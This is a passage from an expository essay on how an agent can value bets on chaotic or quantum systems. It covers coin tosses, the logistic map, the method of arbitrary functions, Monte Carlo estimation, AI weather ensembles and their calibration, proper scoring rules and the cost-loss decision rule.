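The numbers in the last step favor the argument because they imply that the coin spins more than 600 times a second. At forty turns a second, which is closer to a normal toss, the same timing error would change the rotation by about 3% of a turn, so other sources of variation, such as the force of the thumb, would have to account for most of the uncertainty in the outcome. Those might be quantum too, but Albrecht and Phillips don't calculate them, and they describe the estimate as a plausibility argument. Science News' *Rules for computing classical probabilities might depend on quantum randomness* adds that a perfect coin-flipping machine would give the same result every time.

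The case is stronger for gases and liquids. Wallace considers Brownian motion, the random movement of a large particle among many small ones. In classical physics, someone who knew the exact state of the small particles could predict the large one's path, so the probabilities have to come from ignorance. In Wallace's quantum version, nearly every exact state of the surroundings that has the right energy leads to the same probabilities, so even complete knowledge of the surroundings would not remove them. In Physics World's *The quantum coin toss* (2013), the philosopher David Papineau says the general claim is likely to be correct but not very surprising.

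Albrecht and Phillips accept that a single counterexample would refute their claim, and the physicist Sean Carroll proposed one, a bet on the millionth digit of π. Mathematics fixes that digit, so no quantum event can affect it, yet someone who doesn't know it can sensibly give each possible digit a probability of one in ten.

Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness comes from choosing which digit of π to bet on. A bet that pays the digit minus 4.5 pays zero on average over many digits if nobody chooses the positions with the answers in mind, but someone who knows π well could pick only positions where the digit is 9 and win every time. The bet is fair only if the choice of position is unrelated to the digits, and they argue that quantum noise provides such a choice, through the chooser's nerves or a roulette wheel.

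This reply works for positions chosen at random. It is less convincing for positions that follow a simple rule, such as the thousandth, ten-thousandth and hundred-thousandth digits. Those bets are reasonable because the digits of π seem to have no connection with round numbers, which is a matter of mathematics. The bettor lacks only the result of a calculation that could be done with enough computing time.

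Part of the disagreement is about what "probability" covers. Albrecht and Phillips restrict their claim to randomness in physical systems, and exclude a scientist's prior confidence in one theory over another. *Probability is in the Mind* presents the opposing view of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that all probabilities express partial information. A bettor who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, has reason to give heads a probability of one half, even though the coin's physical chance of heads is something else. An agent needs such probabilities to calculate an expected value whether or not it accepts the quantum account of coin tosses.

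### What quantum chance leaves for a planner

Quantum theory gives definite probabilities even for outcomes that cannot be predicted with certainty. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if a radioactive atom decays within its half-life, the time in which such an atom has a 50% chance of decaying. On the standard understanding of quantum theory, no measurement of the atom could reveal in advance whether the ticket will win, but its expected payoff is exactly 0.50.

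The same holds for the pinball. In the quantum calculation Heninger describes, the ball starts as a narrow wave, and each bounce widens the wave at the same rate as the classical error grows, until it covers the whole machine. The calculation then gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place. If the agent knows the score for each place, it can calculate the expected score by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

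The agent often doesn't need quantum equations to find the probabilities. Wallace shows that the classical equation for how a gas's distribution of molecules changes still works if it uses the correct quantum probabilities for each collision, even though classical physics is badly wrong about how individual air molecules collide. *The Quantum Mechanics of Hyperion* compares quantum probabilities with those for a spread of classical starting states, and defines a regime in which the two are approximately equal. Within that regime, an agent can use classical probabilities to estimate the expected value of a bet on Hyperion's orientation, long after it can no longer predict the orientation itself.

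## Choosing a quantity whose average can be known

A chaotic system stretches small errors until exact forecasts fail. The same stretching can make the system's probabilities easier to know, because after enough steps they no longer depend on the agent's initial uncertainty about the state.

Mathematicians call this property mixing. For any region of states A, let P(A) be the share of time the system spends in A over a very long run. In a mixing system, for any two regions A and B, the probability that the system starts in B and is in A after n steps approaches P(A) × P(B) as n grows. This product is the joint probability of two independent events, so after enough steps, knowing that the system started in B doesn't help predict whether it is in A.

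Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues that chaos can be defined as mixing. On her account, chaos adds to ordinary unpredictability by making events far enough in the past almost irrelevant to the probability of anything later.

The logistic-map ticket, which costs 0.30 and pays 1 if x is above 0.75 at step 60, shows how fast this happens. Suppose the agent knows only that x is above 0.75 now. The chance that it is above 0.75 at the next step is zero, because 4x(1 − x) is then always below 0.75. Over the following five steps, the chance is 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and 11/32. Each figure is half as far from 1/3 as the one before, and by the tenth step the chance is within a tenth of a percentage point of 1/3.

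Some systems have long-run averages but never mix. One example is a pointer that turns around a dial by the same irrational fraction of a full circle at every step. In the long run, it spends a third of its time in each third of the dial. But two pointers that start at different positions always stay the same distance apart, so an agent who knows the start to within ten degrees also knows every later position to within ten degrees. That agent would be wrong to give each third of the dial a probability of 1/3 at step 60.

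### Where the one-third comes from

The long-run distribution of the logistic map follows from its exact formula. In this formula, x is sin²θ, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and each step doubles θ. If the doubled angle is more than 90 degrees, subtracting it from 180 degrees brings it back into the range without changing x.

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere in its range. If it lands in a particular one-degree slice after a step, it came from one of two half-degree slices, one below 45 degrees and one above. Together they are one degree wide, so the slice is as probable after the step as before. An even spread of angles therefore stays even, and mixing brings any other smooth spread closer to even.

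To get back to x, note that θ = arcsin √x, which changes with x at a rate of 1/(2√(x(1 − x))) in radians. The range of θ is π/2 radians wide, so its density is 2/π. Multiplying the two gives the density of x:

1/(π√(x(1 − x)))

The density is 0.64 at x = 0.5 and rises steeply towards both ends of the range. x is above 0.75 when θ is above 60 degrees, so the ticket wins for 30 of the 90 degrees, or one third.

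Some starting points never follow this distribution. The rule turns 0.75 into 0.75, so a sequence that starts there stays there, and one that starts at 0.25 reaches 0.75 after one step and then stays. Werndl's standard for a natural long-run distribution requires only that almost all starting points follow it. The exceptions have a total length of zero, so an agent with any smooth probability distribution over x gives them a probability of zero.

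### When outcomes alternate finely

Looking at which starting values win gives the same answer. The interval from 0.3 to 0.3000000001 contains about 40 million separate bands of starting values for which x is above 0.75 at step 60. The losing bands between them are twice as wide. An agent who knows the start to ten decimal places can't tell which band the starting value is in, but any smooth probability distribution over that interval puts about a third of its weight on winning bands.

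This reasoning is called the method of arbitrary functions because the function describing the initial uncertainty can take almost any smooth shape. *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) credits Johannes von Kries with laying its foundations at least ten years before Henri Poincaré, whose name is usually attached to it. Poincaré's example was a roulette wheel. *Less is Different* (2011) explains that the probability of red approaches one half as the number of red and black arcs grows, whatever the details of how the wheel spins and slows down.

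Eberhard Hopf developed the mathematics in the 1930s, and the philosopher Michael Strevens built on it in his book *Bigger Than Chaos*. Strevens calls a mechanism microconstant if its possible initial states divide into many small regions, each with the same proportion leading to a given outcome. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises in notes on the book, any reasonably smooth distribution over the initial states of such a mechanism gives approximately the same probabilities for its outcomes.

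Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, calls that proportion the strike ratio. A wheel with equal red and black sections has a strike ratio of one half for red. Repainting it so that a third of the sections are red changes the ratio to one third. A wheel that wobbles as it turns may have no single ratio.

The uncertainty doesn't have to be much wider than a section for the probability of red to be close to one half. Suppose the wheel's stopping point has a bell-shaped spread. If the standard deviation is half the width of a section, the probability of red can be anywhere from 31% to 69%, depending on where the spread is centred. If it is one section width, the range is 49.5% to 50.5%. If it is two section widths, the probability differs from one half by less than one part in a hundred million.

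The method also explains why the colours of successive spins can be independent even if their speeds are related. A croupier who spins the wheel fast once may tend to spin it fast again. Strevens shows that the colours will still be independent if the pairs of successive speeds are spread smoothly at the scale of the sections.

### Keller's coin toss

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller applied this reasoning to a coin. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) describes his idealised version, in which a coin with no thickness starts heads up, spins end over end without air resistance, and lands without bouncing.

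If the coin leaves the hand at an upward speed u and lands at the same height, it spends 2u/g seconds in the air, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a spin of ω radians per second, it turns through 2uω/g radians. It lands heads up if that total is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns, so the boundaries between heads and tails are the curves

ω = (2n ± ½) × πg/2u, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on

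These curves separate alternating bands of heads and tails on a graph of spin against speed. The bands get narrower as speed and spin increase, and Keller proved that the probability of heads approaches one half as both grow without limit.

The speed and spin of a real toss are far from infinite. In *How does a coin toss?*, George (2019) found from his own tosses that a coin leaves the hand at about four metres per second, which keeps it in the air for 0.82 seconds. At forty turns a second, it makes about 33 turns. A 1.5% increase in either speed or spin adds half a turn and swaps heads for tails.

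The figures for the wheel also apply to a coin toss, with a half-turn as the width of a section. If the coin's total rotation varies from toss to toss with a standard deviation of 1.5%, the probability of heads is within half a percentage point of 50%. Someone who could reduce the standard deviation to 0.75% might get heads up to 69% of the time.

The coin is not chaotic, because an error in its spin grows only in proportion to the time in the air. The method still works if the outcomes alternate finely as the starting conditions vary. In a chaotic system, the agent can get this fine alternation just by waiting. In the logistic map, for example, the bands of starting values that lead to each outcome become half as wide with every step.

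### A bias that symmetry hides

The chance of a coin landing on a given side depends on how the coin moves as well as on the likeness of its two sides, which people usually cite to justify the figure of one half. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery calculated in 2007 that a coin wobbles in flight and so spends more time with its starting side up. They predicted that it would land with that side up about 51% of the time.

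In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested this with 350,757 tosses by 48 people, using 44 kinds of coin. The coins landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time, but they landed heads 50.0% of the time because the starting side varied. Each person's same-side rate fell between 48.7% and 60.1%, and the bias shrank as people made more tosses, possibly because practice reduced the wobble.

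An agent who sees the starting side can therefore make about 1.5 cents per dollar on average by betting on it at even odds. An agent who doesn't see it should still give each side a probability of one half.

A symmetry argument can be wrong by much more for a thick coin. John von Neumann reportedly calculated that a coin will land on its edge one time in three if its thickness is 0.354 times its diameter. That is right if every orientation is equally likely. But a coin spinning end over end passes only through a circle of orientations, and Yong and Mahadevan (2010), in *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin*, calculate that the ratio should then be 0.577. Their formula implies that von Neumann's coin, tossed this way, would land on its edge about 22% of the time. An agent who relied on the symmetry argument and paid 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands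 on its edge would lose money on average.

### Does the method assume what it sets out to explain?

The main objection to the method is that it derives probabilities only from other probabilities that it assumes. The initial distribution of speeds can have many shapes, but it must be smooth at the scale of the bands. The physics of the wheel does not rule out a distribution concentrated on the speeds that produce red, which would give red a probability well above one half.

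One reply is that the requirement becomes weaker at higher spin speeds and disappears in the limit of infinite speed. Strevens rejects this because people spin wheels at ordinary speeds, and how a wheel would behave at enormous speeds has no bearing on what it actually does.

Strevens's own solution replaces the initial probabilities with facts about frequencies. The outcome has a probability equal to the strike ratio if the actual starting speeds are smoothly spread in nearly all long series of spins. Philosophers have not settled on this answer. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), Strevens and two other defenders of the method, Marshall Abrams and Jacob Rosenthal, disagree mainly about how to justify the initial distribution without using probabilities to explain probabilities.

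A planner has to check for smoothness, though it can do without a theory of what probability is. Smoothness sometimes fails. Engineers at Harvard built Diaconis a coin-flipping machine, and Kestenbaum (2004) reports in *The Not So Random Coin Toss* that a coin launched in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way. Anyone who has seen one of the machine's tosses should not give heads a probability of one half on the next. People can also make smoothness fail deliberately. Mahadevan and Yong point out that someone could profit by learning a toss that looks like a flip but only wobbles. Assuming smoothness is safest when nobody who controls the start can aim for a particular band, or has a reason to.

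### Describing a system by a summary

The ticket's payoff depends only on whether x is above 0.75, so an agent could track that and ignore x's exact value. This is coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few large-scale quantities and leaving out the detail.

For the logistic map, the labels "above" and "below" 0.75 follow a simple rule. "Above" is always followed by "below", and "below" is followed by either label with equal probability. If p is the long-run share of steps spent above 0.75, then p must equal half of the remaining share, (1 − p)/2, which again makes p one third. An agent could learn this rule by watching the labels, without seeing x or its formula. It would also know not to buy a ticket on the step right after an "above".

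The summary works this well because the map leaves its dividing line, 0.75, unchanged. If the line were at 0.9, the chance of the next label would depend on earlier labels as well as the current one, so an agent that remembered only the latest label would lose useful information.

Brownian motion is a more general case from physics. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) describes how a particle's path depends on the movements of the surrounding molecules, while the probability density of its position, averaged over those movements, follows a deterministic equation. An agent can therefore calculate how a drop of ink will spread without being able to predict where any one particle will go.

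John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, argues that much of the world can be treated this way. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* defines an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that is relevant "far away" in space or time. In a sealed tank of gas, for example, collisions almost immediately make the positions of individual molecules unpredictable. But the collisions don't change the number of molecules or, if the tank is well insulated, their total energy. Together with the tank's volume, these determine the pressure, which anyone outside needs to know to judge whether the tank will burst.

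Wentworth says that, empirically, such summaries are usually short compared with the full description. He adds that something like this must often be true for science to work the way it does. More ambitiously, he hypothesizes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same ones.

The argument gives a planner good reason to look for short summaries, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. Some small details don't average out and have large effects. Cells copy a genetic mutation, for example, and one wrong digit in a password matters as much as ten. A summary that suits one decision can also be useless for another. For instance, you can't tell from the tank's pressure whether the gas is poisonous.

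### Weather models that leave out the small scales

AI weather models are coarse-grained too, because their training data leave out most small, fast motion. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this omission helps forecasts. They based the argument on two networks from a set of twelve, all with the same design. Some received only the slow variables of the artificial system and others received the fast ones as well, at intervals of one, five or ten time steps.

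The networks with the most complete data were about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than those with the coarsest data, but they came closest to reproducing the butterfly effect Lorenz described, in which smaller errors grow faster. The coarse networks were still chaotic, but their small and large errors grew at the same slow rate.

A similar pattern appeared in the Pangu-Weather model, which has four networks that forecast one, three, six or 24 hours ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network repeatedly on its own output. The 24-hour network stayed above the usual threshold for useful skill for 9.3 days, and the one-hour network for 2.0 days. Small disturbances grew much faster in the one-hour network, in a way that resembled the butterfly effect.

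The Pangu-Weather result is harder to interpret because a one-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day, so its mistakes have more chances to build up. The network also produced variations at the smallest scales that barely exist in the weather record, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat as a warning sign. The artificial system gives cleaner evidence. In networks given only its slow variables, errors still grew slowly even at the shortest time step, so the missing variables affected error growth, not just the number of steps.

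The coarse models leave out details that can matter to a planner. One sign of this is that similar networks can also run the weather backwards. A network trained on past weather to predict the previous day's state stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward-running counterpart. Predicting backwards should be practically impossible, because reversing time in the real equations turns friction into a force that magnifies errors explosively. The networks have evidently learned a smoother system than the atmosphere.

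Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing motion also explains why AI models predict unprecedented extremes poorly, and whether it distorts probability forecasts that depend on how fast errors grow. They cite earlier work in which simple data-driven models with missing variables failed to reproduce how a system responds to an outside push. A planner's action is an outside push, so a model that forecasts an undisturbed system well may still mispredict the action's effect.

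### When the average fails as well

Some systems have more than one long-run regime, and the initial state determines which one they enter. Suppose a second logistic map runs on the negative numbers as a mirror image of the first, and x can never cross zero. A ticket that pays if x is above 0.75 wins a third of the time if x started positive, and never if x started negative. An agent who thinks the two starts equally likely should value the ticket at 1/6 and refuse to pay 0.30 for it. Learning the sign of x would help this agent more than learning another ten decimal places of x.

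If the starting states that lead to different regimes are finely interleaved, the method of arbitrary functions can give the probability of each regime. If they form large, separate regions, the agent has to find out which region it is in.

In other systems, the statistics drift. Suppose the 4 in the rule 4x(1 − x) slowly falls. By the time it reaches 3.2, the sequence alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80, so x is above 0.75 at every other step and a single reading is enough to predict the rest. Once it falls below 3, the rule can't produce a value above 0.75, so the ticket is worthless, but an agent relying on old frequencies would still pay 0.30 for it.

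An agent can handle a drifting multiplier if it knows how the multiplier will change, because it can include the multiplier in the state. If the drift is slow and chaotic, the agent needs a record long enough to cover many of the multiplier's swings. If the multiplier is fixed but the agent has misjudged it, the world model is wrong, and a longer forecast from the same model won't reveal the error.

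Payoffs that depend on fine detail are hard to choose between, even when the system mixes and its statistics are stable. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the tenth decimal digit of x at step 60 is even, and another pays 1 if it is odd. The agent knows that each ticket is worth about 0.50, but can't tell which one will pay.

Coarse averages can also badly misestimate the value of a bet on a narrow target. Under the exact long-run distribution, a ticket that pays a billion if x lands in an interval one billionth wide around 0.001 has an expected payoff of about 10. An agent that records only which tenth of the range x falls in would know that x is below 0.1 about 20% of the time. It would assume an even spread within that tenth and value the ticket at about 2.

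### Testing a proposed quantity

These failures suggest a test that a planner can run before relying on an average:

1. Estimate the average from two differently shaped spreads of initial states, both consistent with what the agent knows. If the results differ by more than sampling error, the start still matters and the agent should use its actual uncertainty, not the long-run distribution.
2. Repeat the estimate from states that are far apart. A lasting difference points to more than one regime.
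3. Compare the early and late parts of a long record of the real system. A difference that persists after allowing for known cycles, such as the seasons, suggests drift.
4. Add some of the detail that the summary leaves out, and see whether the average payoff changes. In the narrow-target example, sorting x into thousandths would expose the mistake.
5. If the plan involves changing the system, check the model against cases where somebody made a similar change.

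How closely the estimates must agree depends on the decision. The skilled tosser's coin might land heads anywhere from 31% to 69% of the time, depending on exactly how the throws are centred, so the probability of heads fails the first check. A ticket that pays 1 on heads is still worth buying at 0.30, because its expected payout is at least 0.31. At 0.45, the agent would need to study the tosser before deciding whether to buy.

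## Estimating an average with many simulations and checking it

The buyer of the logistic-map ticket could calculate the chance of a win, one third, from the map's exact formula. Most systems have no such formula, so an agent has to estimate the average by simulation. The usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, has four steps:

1. Draw an initial state at random from those that fit what the agent knows. For the ticket, this is a number within about one ten-billionth of 0.3.
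2. Run the world model from that state. For the ticket, this means applying the rule 4x(1 − x) sixty times.
3. Record the payoff, which is 1 if x ends above 0.75 and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Repeat this N times with a new draw each time, and average the payoffs.

Each pass through the first three steps is a rollout, one simulated future.

The agent has to average the payoffs, not the states. The long-run average of x is 0.5, so an agent who checked whether the average final value of x was above 0.75 would think the ticket worthless. Weather forecasts can go wrong in the same way. If half the runs have a strong west wind and half an equally strong east wind, the average wind is zero, although a turbine would turn in every run. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found that GraphCast, whose forecasts resemble an average of many possible futures, greatly underestimates wind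 speeds.

### The error of an average

Let σ be the standard deviation of the payoff across runs, so its variance is σ². Variances of independent quantities add, so the total of N independent payoffs has variance Nσ². Dividing the total by N gives the average and divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. Its square root, σ/√N, is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

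The ticket pays 1 with probability 1/3, so σ² is 1/3 × 2/3 and σ is 0.47. With 100 runs, the standard error is 0.047, which is more than the 0.033 gap between the ticket's value and its price. The estimate would fall below the price of 0.30 about one time in five. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.015, and the estimate would fall below the price only about 1% of the time, which is just enough to justify buying. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs.

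This derivation doesn't involve the number of variables in the system, because a run produces one payoff however many variables the model tracks. Extra variables make each run take more computation and may change σ, but they don't otherwise increase the number of runs an agent needs. In a systematic search, the number of runs does depend on the number of variables. Each state in GenCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, has 84 quantities at about a million points, or some 87 million numbers. If an agent tried every combination of just two values for each of them, the number of runs would be 26 million digits long.

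By step 60, rounding has made each simulated x wrong, but the share of wins should still be close to one third because mixing makes the final distribution insensitive to small disturbances along the way.

The standard error measures only the error from running a limited number of simulations. If the initial states come from the wrong distribution, or the model is wrong, more runs will shrink the standard error without correcting the resulting bias.

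### Ensembles of weather forecasts

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed a way to forecast the probabilities of different weather directly. *Stochastic dynamic prediction* treats the laws of the atmosphere as deterministic and the initial state as uncertain. Probability then flows through the space of possible states, with its total staying constant. The equation for this flow can generally be solved only approximately. *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (2014) explains that Epstein tracked the mean and variance of each variable and the covariances between variables, well before computers could produce ensemble forecasts.

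A model with a million variables has about 500 billion covariances. In 1974 Cecil Leith studied a Monte Carlo alternative to tracking them all, in which forecasters draw a limited number of initial states and run the ordinary model from each. Leutbecher and Palmer call such sampling the only feasible way to estimate how the full distribution evolves.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gets its initial states partly from data assimilation, which combines observations with a short forecast to estimate the current weather. Repeating this with slightly different inputs gives a set of states that all fit the observations reasonably well. ECMWF then adds singular vectors, the disturbances that grow fastest early in the forecast. *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate* describes them as a way to find the unstable part of the initial uncertainty.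 With only about 50 runs and millions of variables, purely random disturbances would rarely include the combinations that grow quickly, and the forecasts in the ensemble would vary too little.

Forecasters need to vary the model as well as the initial state, because both are uncertain. A model with grid points nine kilometres apart can't represent individual clouds, so it uses formulas for their average effect. But the same large-scale weather can occur with many different arrangements of clouds, each of which would affect it slightly differently. Forecasters add randomness to the model to represent this. ECMWF's older method multiplied the combined effect of all the processes represented by such formulas by a random factor. In slides, Balsamo (2023) announced its replacement by a method that varies uncertain quantities inside the individual formulas.

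### Checking the probabilities

Probability forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, if many days have a 30% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 30% of them. A single day can't show whether a 30% forecast was right, so forecasters group past forecasts by probability and compare each group's probability with how often the event happened.

Rasp, Babenko and colleagues made this comparison for 1 mm of rain in six hours in *WeatherNext 3* (2026). ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and Google's earlier AI ensemble, WeatherNext 2, were both overconfident, meaning their probabilities were too extreme. WeatherNext 3 was better calibrated throughout its 15-day forecasts. It had some advantage in this test because its training data included the same satellite-based rainfall record.

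Forecasters also compare an ensemble's spread with its error. In a good ensemble, the real weather should look like one more member. If the N members and the real outcome all come from the same distribution with variance σ², the squared error of the ensemble mean should average σ² + σ²/N. The first term is the variation in the real outcome, and the second is the sampling error of the mean. With 50 members, the typical error should be only about 1% larger than the spread. If the error is much larger than the spread, the ensemble is overconfident.

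If an ensemble is overconfident, the real temperature also falls outside its range too often. Fifty members divide the possible temperatures into 51 intervals, including the open-ended ones below the lowest member and above the highest. The real temperature should be equally likely to fall in each, so it should be outside the ensemble 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time. If the ensemble has only half the spread it should, and the distributions are bell-shaped, this happens about 27% of the time. A chart of how often the real temperature falls in each interval is then U-shaped instead of flat.

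Price and colleagues made an ensemble by running GraphCast from varied initial states, with extra disturbances added to widen the spread. The ensemble was still overconfident, with a spread smaller than its error and a U-shaped rank histogram. GenCast, which adds randomness at every step, usually had a spread close to its error and a flat rank histogram.

GraphCast's lack of a butterfly effect may not be the main reason for the narrow ensemble, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that larger disturbances grow in AI models much as they do in physics-based ones. Another cause is that models trained to minimise squared error produce overly smooth forecasts, which makes the members of an ensemble too similar (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*).

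An ensemble can also be too wide, as Lang and Magnusson report for many upper-air variables in ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS. They think this is probably because AIFS ENS starts from disturbances designed for the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors.

These checks can miss faults that cancel out. An ensemble that is overconfident in winter and underconfident in summer may look perfectly calibrated over a whole year, so an agent should check the ensemble separately in the kinds of situation where it will make decisions.

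### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives the ticket a one-third chance at every step and Laplace's demon, which knows every result, are both perfectly calibrated, but the demon's forecasts are more informative. Forecasters use scoring rules to measure calibration and information together.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is q and a forecaster states p, the average score is

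q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. A rule with this property, that honest probabilities get the best average score, is a proper scoring rule. Simply measuring the distance between the probability and the outcome is not proper, as the ticket shows:

| Stated chance of a win | Average Brier score | Average distance from the outcome |
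|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.10 | 0.277 | 0.367 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 0.60 | 0.293 | 0.533 |

A forecaster does best under the Brier score by giving the true probability of one third, but does best under the simple distance by declaring a win impossible. The demon gets a perfect Brier score of 0 because it correctly gives every ticket a probability of 0 or 1.

For quantities such as temperature, forecasters mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives a version for ensembles, which is the members' average distance from the outcome minus half their average distance from each other.

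Suppose one ensemble predicts temperatures of 18, 20, 22 and 24 degrees, and a narrower one predicts 20, 21, 21 and 22. If the temperature turns out to be 25, the members of each ensemble are off by 4 degrees on average. The score subtracts half the average distance between members, which is 1.25 for the wide ensemble and 0.375 for the narrow one. The wide ensemble therefore scores 2.75 and the narrow one 3.625, where lower is better. If the temperature is 21, the wide ensemble scores 0.75 and the narrow one 0.125. If both outcomes are equally common, the wide ensemble has the better average score, 1.75 against 1.875. The narrow one would have the better average if temperatures near 21 were much more common.

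Small ensembles get slightly worse scores just because they have fewer members. The fair score corrects for this. ECMWF describes a study of how well tests with only two to eight members can predict changes in the score of a full 50-member ensemble. If they predict those changes well, trying out improvements would take much less computation.

Forecasters usually report the improvement over a reference forecast. The skill score in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's CRPS to the reference's, so a CRPS 10% below the reference's gives a skill score of 0.1.

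### AI ensembles

A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures. An AI ensemble needs each run to produce one plausible future, so its model must be trained differently. GenCast uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It repeatedly refines random noise into a possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later. Starting again from new noise produces another ensemble member.

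AIFS ENS and the WeatherNext models instead add noise inside the network and are trained to achieve a low CRPS. Each forecast step takes one pass through the network, whereas diffusion takes many.

The table compares three AI ensembles, each of which forecasts 15 days ahead.

| Ensemble | Members | Approximate grid spacing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast (2023) | 50 | 28 km | Better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 measures |
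| AIFS ENS (2025) | 51 | 31 km | Up to 25% better than the physics-based ensemble for upper-air variables |
| WeatherNext 3 (2026) | 64 | 11 km at the surface, 28 km above | About 10% better than the second version of AIFS ENS for upper-air variables in the first week |

The last of these figures comes from six weeks of live forecasts in July and August 2026, which Rasp and colleagues call a relatively small sample. Over all of 2024, WeatherNext 3 improved on WeatherNext 2 by roughly 5% for upper-air variables, which made its forecasts as good as those the older model produced about six hours closer to the event.

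These ensembles take little computation to run. A 15-day GenCast run takes about eight minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and different chips can produce different members at the same time. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor. ECMWF put AIFS ENS into operation on 1 July 2025 and says it runs over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy (ECMWF, 2025). Such comparisons may leave out training. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the US weather agency's estimate of a 91–99% saving leaves it out.

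When each run takes little compute, forecasters can use larger ensembles. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) reports that Google now generates 1,000 scenarios for each tropical cyclone. If a port has a 10% chance of a direct hit, the standard error of the estimated chance is 4.2 percentage points with 50 members and 0.9 with 1,000.

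AI ensembles can also estimate averages more than two weeks ahead, which is usually given as the limit for forecasting exact weather. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes an experimental ECMWF ensemble that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble from week two onwards. The experimental ensemble's forecast from 29 November 2026 favours a mild Christmas week in most of Europe, about 1 °C above normal. Snell describes such forecasts as a shift in likelihood, not a precise prediction.

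A forecast with good average scores can still have weaknesses that matter to a particular user. When Lang and Magnusson compared both ensembles with weather station measurements, the physics-based ensemble still predicted surface winds better than AIFS ENS. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the heaviest rain. AIFS ENS underestimated it more, probably in part because its grid is coarser.

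Past scores can also become out of date. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that when ECMWF changed the system that supplies the initial states, errors in the first version's temperature forecasts near the ground rose by up to 20%. Further training on data from the new system almost eliminated the problem.

Another weakness affects payoffs that depend on several places at once. As Beucler and colleagues point out, training with the CRPS often calibrates each variable separately, and sometimes each location, which doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are realistic in combination. Suppose ten towns on a river each have a 10% chance of flooding, and the forecast for each town is calibrated. The chance that all ten flood could still be 10%, if the floods always happen together, or one in ten billion, if they are independent.

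The evidence on forecasts that combine several locations is fairly encouraging. Price and colleagues added up the predicted output of neighbouring wind farms and found GenCast's forecasts of the total about 20% better than the physics-based ensemble's for the first two days. Rasp and colleagues found no systematic loss of skill in WeatherNext 3 for rainfall over larger areas, even though its single members contain hexagonal patterns from the model's internal grid and sudden temperature jumps every six hours. A planner can test an ensemble for its own decision by calculating the payoff in each member of past ensembles and scoring those payoffs against what happened.

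### When to pay for protection

The cost-loss rule, which dates from 1952, turns the probability p of a harmful event into a decision about whether to protect against it. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss L, so the expected loss is p × L. An agent should therefore protect itself when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. The same rule applies to the ticket, which is worth buying when the chance of a win is greater than the price divided by the prize.

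Suppose preparing for a heatwave would cost a city $50,000, and an extreme one would cause $1 million of harm if the city did nothing, so C/L is 0.05. If 4 of an ensemble's 50 members predict extreme heat, the estimated probability is 8%, and the expected loss without preparation is $80,000. Preparing saves $30,000 on average, although the heatwave probably won't come. If only 2 members predict extreme heat, the expected loss is $40,000, and preparing isn't worth the cost. This assumes that preparation prevents all the harm. If it prevents half, the city should prepare only when the probability is above 10%.

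If the true chance of extreme heat is 8% but an overconfident ensemble is so narrow that no member reaches it, the city won't prepare, and will be $30,000 worse off on average than if it had. The same error wouldn't affect a business for which protection costs half as much as the potential loss, because it shouldn't pay for protection at either 0% or 8%.

Price and colleagues measured the benefit of better forecasts by relative economic value, which is 0 for a user who relies only on long-run frequencies and 1 for a user with perfect forecasts. For a day-ahead forecast of the hottest weather in seven years, GenCast's value was 1.9 times that of the physics-based ensemble when C/L was 0.05. For tropical cyclones with C/L at 0.01, its value was 11% higher than the ensemble's one day ahead and 106% higher five days ahead. The ticket buyer with ten decimal places makes money but scores 0, because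 the long-run frequency is already enough to justify buying.

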